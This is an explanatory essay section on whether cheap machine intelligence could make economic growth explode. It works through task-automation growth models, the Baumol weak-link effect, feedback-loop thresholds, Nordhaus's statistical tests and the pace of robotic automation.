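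The most capable models will probably stay metered the longest. A company that can spend $10 million on compute for a single mathematical proof has a use for every chip it can get, and so would a laboratory in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A coding job that costs $10 this year may well be part of a basic subscription in 2031, but by then the owners of the best models will be charging by the job for work that nobody can buy today.

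## Would cheap machine intelligence make the whole economy grow explosively?

Cheap machine intelligence would probably raise economic growth gradually at first, because the economy also needs building, repairing, nursing and other work that takes more than thinking. Growth could become explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if machines also took over nearly all of that work. Results from economists' models range from 2.5% growth in 2075 to infinite income before 2060. So far, AI has had little measurable effect on output.

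American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by the economist Charles Jones. At that rate income doubles every 35 years, whereas at 30% a year it would double in less than three. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers transformed daily life without changing the long-run growth rate. Desktop computers are now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users' productivity has grown far less.

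Jones suggests, based on this record, that each great invention may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI may do the same for a while longer. But earlier machines always left people with essential work to do, so the record doesn't show what would happen if machines left them none.

### The Baumol effect

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They divide the economy's work into tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and then capital (machines, buildings, software and chips) does it. Growth then depends on the tasks not yet automated.

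Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and customers want one hour of nursing with every chair they buy. Each worker can make one chair or provide one hour of nursing a day, so 50 people make chairs and 50 work as nurses. Then machines make the chair makers ten times as productive. About nine people can now make 91 chairs while the other 91 work as nurses, and output rises by 82%. After another tenfold improvement, about one person makes 99 chairs and the other 99 work as nurses, but output rises by only 9%. The economy can never produce more than 100 of each a day, however good the chair-making machines become.

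Chairs also fall from half of all spending to about 1%, because they have become so cheap. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967. When some work becomes much more productive, the work that improves slowly comes to take up most of the spending and most of the workers. In the classic case, farming's share of both output and employment has fallen towards zero as it has become more productive. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

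Computers have followed a similar path. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income earned by computers rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, because prices fell faster than use grew. Spending on computers was also rising in the 1990s, so the current rise in AI spending doesn't show that AI will avoid the Baumol effect.

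The effect occurs only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. In the example, σ is 0 because no number of chairs can replace a missing nurse.

### Steady, faster and explosive growth

Automation can continue for a very long time without making growth explode. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, then after a century people do only 13% of the tasks they started with. Because the same number of people work on fewer tasks, they get more of each one done, and output rises. When Aghion and colleagues simulated this kind of automation, growth settled at a steady rate and workers still earned about two thirds of all income, even though machines did almost all the tasks.

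That steady path requires automation to be the only kind of progress. If machines also keep getting better at the tasks they already do, growth or capital's share of income tends to rise, and sometimes both do.

Automating research in the same gradual way makes growth faster. In Jones's earlier theory, long-run growth depends on the number of researchers increasing. Automation has a similar effect to adding researchers, because it lets a fixed number of them concentrate on fewer tasks. Suppose the returns to research, *r*, are one third, as estimates for the whole US economy suggest, and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Technology then improves by 1% a year. If automation has the same effect as a further 3% a year growth in researchers, technology improves by 2% a year, which is twice as fast but still a constant rate.

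Full automation could make growth accelerate in two ways, which Aghion and colleagues call Type I and Type II explosions. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising but output stays finite at every date. This happens if machines do all the work of producing goods and services while technology keeps improving.

For example, suppose an economy invests 20% of its output each year and has capital worth two and a half years of output. Investment adds 8% to the capital each year, and if 5% wears out, capital grows by 3%. When machines do all the work, 3% more machines produce 3% more output without more people. If better technology then doubles what each machine produces, investing the same 20% of output makes capital grow by 11% a year. Growth keeps speeding up, but only as fast as technology improves.

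In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. This can happen if machines do all the research and *r* is above 1, even if people still make the goods. More output lets the economy build more research machines, which develop better technology, which raises output again. As with the software loop, some limit would stop this growth before output became infinite.

If σ is exactly 1, an explosion doesn't even require full automation. Suppose machines do a share *a* of production and a share *b* of research. A 1% improvement in technology pays for extra machines, which produce extra output, which pays for more machines, until output has risen by 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) per cent. The extra machines then increase research effort, and technology improves by *b* × *r* per cent for each 1% increase in machines. Growth explodes if the whole loop returns more than it started with:

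*b* × *r* ÷ (1 − *a*) > 1

The table shows how much of production machines must do to meet this condition.

| Returns to research (r) | If machines do half of research | If machines do all of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | More than 83% | More than 67% |
| 1/2 | More than 75% | More than 50% |
| 1 | More than 50% | More than 0% |

The economist Phil Trammell found an error in the original proof of this condition and gave a correct proof, so the result still holds. The condition is much harder to satisfy if σ is below 1. In that case, a fixed set of human tasks prevents an explosion, however small the set is, just as it limits partly automated research.

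An intelligence explosion might therefore leave output almost unchanged. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that becomes infinitely good at every cognitive task. If production also needs physical work, which seems hard to dispute, the AI would add only a finite amount to output. It could still cause an explosion indirectly, by inventing ways to make physical work ever more productive. But some physical processes face firm limits. Computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, partly because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much heat an engine can turn into work.

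They also describe a problem of incentives. If some steps in research still need people, and AI makes each invention obsolete almost as soon as it appears, companies would earn little from an invention and have little reason to pay the people it requires. Progress could then slow. But this isn't a firm limit on growth, because governments already fund research that companies find unprofitable and could fund this work too.

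### When several weak loops combine

The strongest case for explosive growth relies on several feedback loops. In a 2026 working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek combine two kinds. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if a 1% improvement in technology leads, through all the loops combined, to a further improvement of more than 1%.

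Neither loop has to be strong enough alone, because feedback from several sources adds up, as with the two laboratories in Burtsev's model. If a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% through software research and 0.25% through better chips and higher research spending, the total is 1.05%, so each round of gains is larger than the last. A software explosion that would otherwise slow down could therefore continue with help from the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues add that higher output could pay for more chips and data, which may ease the shortages that limit the software loop.

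In one simulation by Davidson and co-authors, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the research in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, which no company has achieved, and its six-year figure is not a literal forecast. Building data centres and chip factories takes time, which limits how quickly extra income can become extra research.

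How much the 5% contributes also depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, unlimited AI work on 5% of a field's tasks can increase its research by at most 8%. Progress could still spread from software to other fields, but automation within those fields would add little.

*GATE* (2025) describes a larger simulation that Epoch AI built to explore such scenarios. It has three connected parts. The first calculates how AI improves as companies spend more on compute and find better algorithms. The second converts this progress into the share of the economy's tasks that machines can do. The third is a growth model in which ideas get harder to find, investors decide how much to spend, and expanding very quickly costs extra. Higher output funds more compute, which automates more tasks and raises output further.

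Users can change the model's assumptions and policies and see the resulting paths for investment, automation and growth. Jones and Tonetti list it among several models that show explosive growth is possible.

### How weak links slow growth down

Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed case against a sudden explosion. They call the tasks that hold the economy back "weak links". They set σ at 0.3, partly because a review of many studies found an average of about 0.3 for substitution between capital and labour. Another reason is that the share of income earned by computers has been falling, as we would expect if σ were below 1.

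They first calculate what would happen if AI did some work in unlimited amounts at no cost. If that work now accounts for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by this factor:

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country less than 1% richer. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, accounts for about a third. Automating all of it would raise output by 19%, equal to about nine years of ordinary growth. This estimate assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.3, where a higher σ means cognitive work can more easily replace other inputs. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, 238% if it were 0.75, and infinite if it were 1.

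The 19% is too low because the calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output in the same model, with the same stock of machines, would rise by about 48%. This is still a one-time gain rather than explosive growth, but it shows that much of the benefit of automation comes from displaced workers moving into other jobs.

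### What past automation suggests

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimated the effects of automation since 1950. They needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate when each was automated. By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

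Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

These figures depend on ChatGPT's judgement. If automation actually happened half as fast, the estimated minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to check whether the answers are consistent.

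They then simulate the future in a model where machines can both do research and produce goods. In one version, AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table combines results from their paper with newer figures from a talk Jones gave in May 2026.

| | Past patterns continue | Everything improves like computers |
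|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |
| Strength of the feedback (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual result | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

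In the slow version, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast version, it reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Even the fast version is gradual compared with Davidson and co-authors' six years. People still do some tasks throughout, and output depends on those tasks until almost none are left. The economy is already behind the fast version, which starts with growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the actual rate.

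Jones and Tonetti assume that *r*, the quantity estimated earlier, is one third for the whole economy. The feedback is then strong enough for explosive growth only if a 1% improvement in technology eventually increases research spending by more than 3%. The increase is about 2.9% in the slow version of the model and about 6.2% in the fast version.

The slow version is therefore very close to the threshold. Jones and Tonetti put the rate of automation since 1950 at around 2% of the remaining tasks a year. Using 2% instead of 1.7% in their approximate formula raises the strength of the feedback to about 1.1, which is enough to make the economy eventually explode when it otherwise never would. The change would make little difference for several decades, because feedback just above the threshold builds up slowly.

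So the model supports slow acceleration much better than it supports the claim that growth will never explode. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. The benefits depend on strengthening nearly every link in the chain, whereas breaking one link can do great damage, for example if someone uses AI to attack the financial system.

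### Do the statistics show an explosion coming?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, final version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. He identified the key question as how easily information can replace conventional inputs, such as workers and physical materials. If it can replace them easily, cheaper computing can eventually drive growth by itself.

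*Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post about an earlier version of the study, describes one of his simulations. In it, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive each year, and σ between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because σ is above 1, capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation never changes.

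Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model, and four failed because the statistics were moving in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing down when the model predicted it would speed up. The model also predicts that capital's share of income will approach 100% as an explosion nears. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post that summarises the tests, Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was not near and would not come before 2100.

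More recent figures give a similar result. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 100% in about 2170.

But such tests can only detect an explosion that has already begun to affect the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti show that today's statistics are a poor guide to the distant future. In their slow version, they compare an economy that eventually automates everything, one that always keeps a few human tasks, and one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without disappearing. Growth explodes in the first and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, but all three economies look the same for the next 75 years.

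Capital's share can also stay constant while growth accelerates, as it does in one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations. Nordhaus's tests are therefore good evidence that no explosion was under way when he wrote, but weak evidence about one that would start only when AI can do most jobs.

Companies have not noticed much effect from AI either. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their companies. This makes a large effect on the economy so far very unlikely, but a small one is possible, because an executive could easily miss a gain of half a per cent a year. The survey is also weak evidence about the effect of models that companies have only just begun to use.

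Published forecasts for the next decade are small enough to be hard to notice at first. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and put the figure at 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have raised productivity by about 1% in the first case and 7% in the second. Neither would be explosive, though the higher figure would increase American productivity growth by more than half its average since 1950.

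National output may also be a poor measure of what matters most about AI. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could be worth more to people than faster growth. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's might reduce measured output at first, because families would spend less on nursing homes.

### How well can tasks replace one another?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. There is good evidence that σ is below 1 across the whole economy. Most studies of capital and labour find this, and computers' share of income has fallen as they have become cheaper.

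These estimates come from a period when each machine did a narrow range of tasks and people did everything else, so they show the effects of incomplete automation. If general-purpose AI could learn almost any task, σ would matter less, because few human tasks would be left to limit growth.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further, arguing that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The argument about σ is right for human labour but too strong as a general claim. Energy, land or raw materials could become the weak link in an economy run entirely by machines, and a low σ would make a shortage of any of them more damaging. Bayesian Investor accepts that limits such as energy would remain.

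### How fast will automation spread?

The two camps also extrapolate from different trends. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and in their fast version they take over 4%. Tadepalli estimated from METR's time horizons that better software alone would reduce the human share of AI research by about 69% a year. If the whole economy changed at that rate, after four years people would be doing less than 1% of the tasks they do today.

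Neither trend is a reliable guide to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could do hours of work unattended, so the data can't show whether automation has sped up since. The time horizons measure what AI can do on well-defined software tasks, not what companies have handed over to it. In his talk, Jones gave self-driving cars as an example of slow adoption. They were still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 robot race across the American desert.

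AI could spread faster than cars, since a company can start using a new model without replacing equipment. Office work may therefore follow the faster trend more closely, at least where mistakes are easy to catch. Physical work and jobs that depend on trust or legal responsibility will probably change more slowly. An average across these kinds of work can mislead, because the slowest kinds matter most when σ is low.

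### Can machines do physical work?

If AI automated only work done at a computer, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies a large but limited gain. Explosive growth would require robots or some other way to automate physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and comforting an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

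Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots that can match a typical person by about 2030, and thinks this date explains nearly all of the disagreement with Jones, whose slower scenario implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can already learn new skills and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. People might keep doing some tasks, such as dementia care, without slowing growth much, if the industries that build robots, chips and power stations didn't depend on those tasks.

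That exception matters because an explosion requires automating only the work that produces more machines and better technology. But even good robots would not be enough unless they also paid for themselves quickly. In the example of a fully automated economy, capital grew by only 3% a year because the economy invested 20% of its output and had capital worth two and a half years of output. For capital to grow by 30% a year with the same rates of investment and wear, a machine would have to produce output worth its own cost in about seven months. If the economy invested half of its output, the machine would have about seventeen months to do so.

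Chips that rent for several times their cost can pay for themselves quickly during a shortage, but factories, power stations and buildings usually take many years. Explosive growth would require AI to make those much cheaper and faster to build as well. The time a robot-run industry takes to pay for and build a copy of itself would therefore be a better sign of an approaching explosion than the price of a token.
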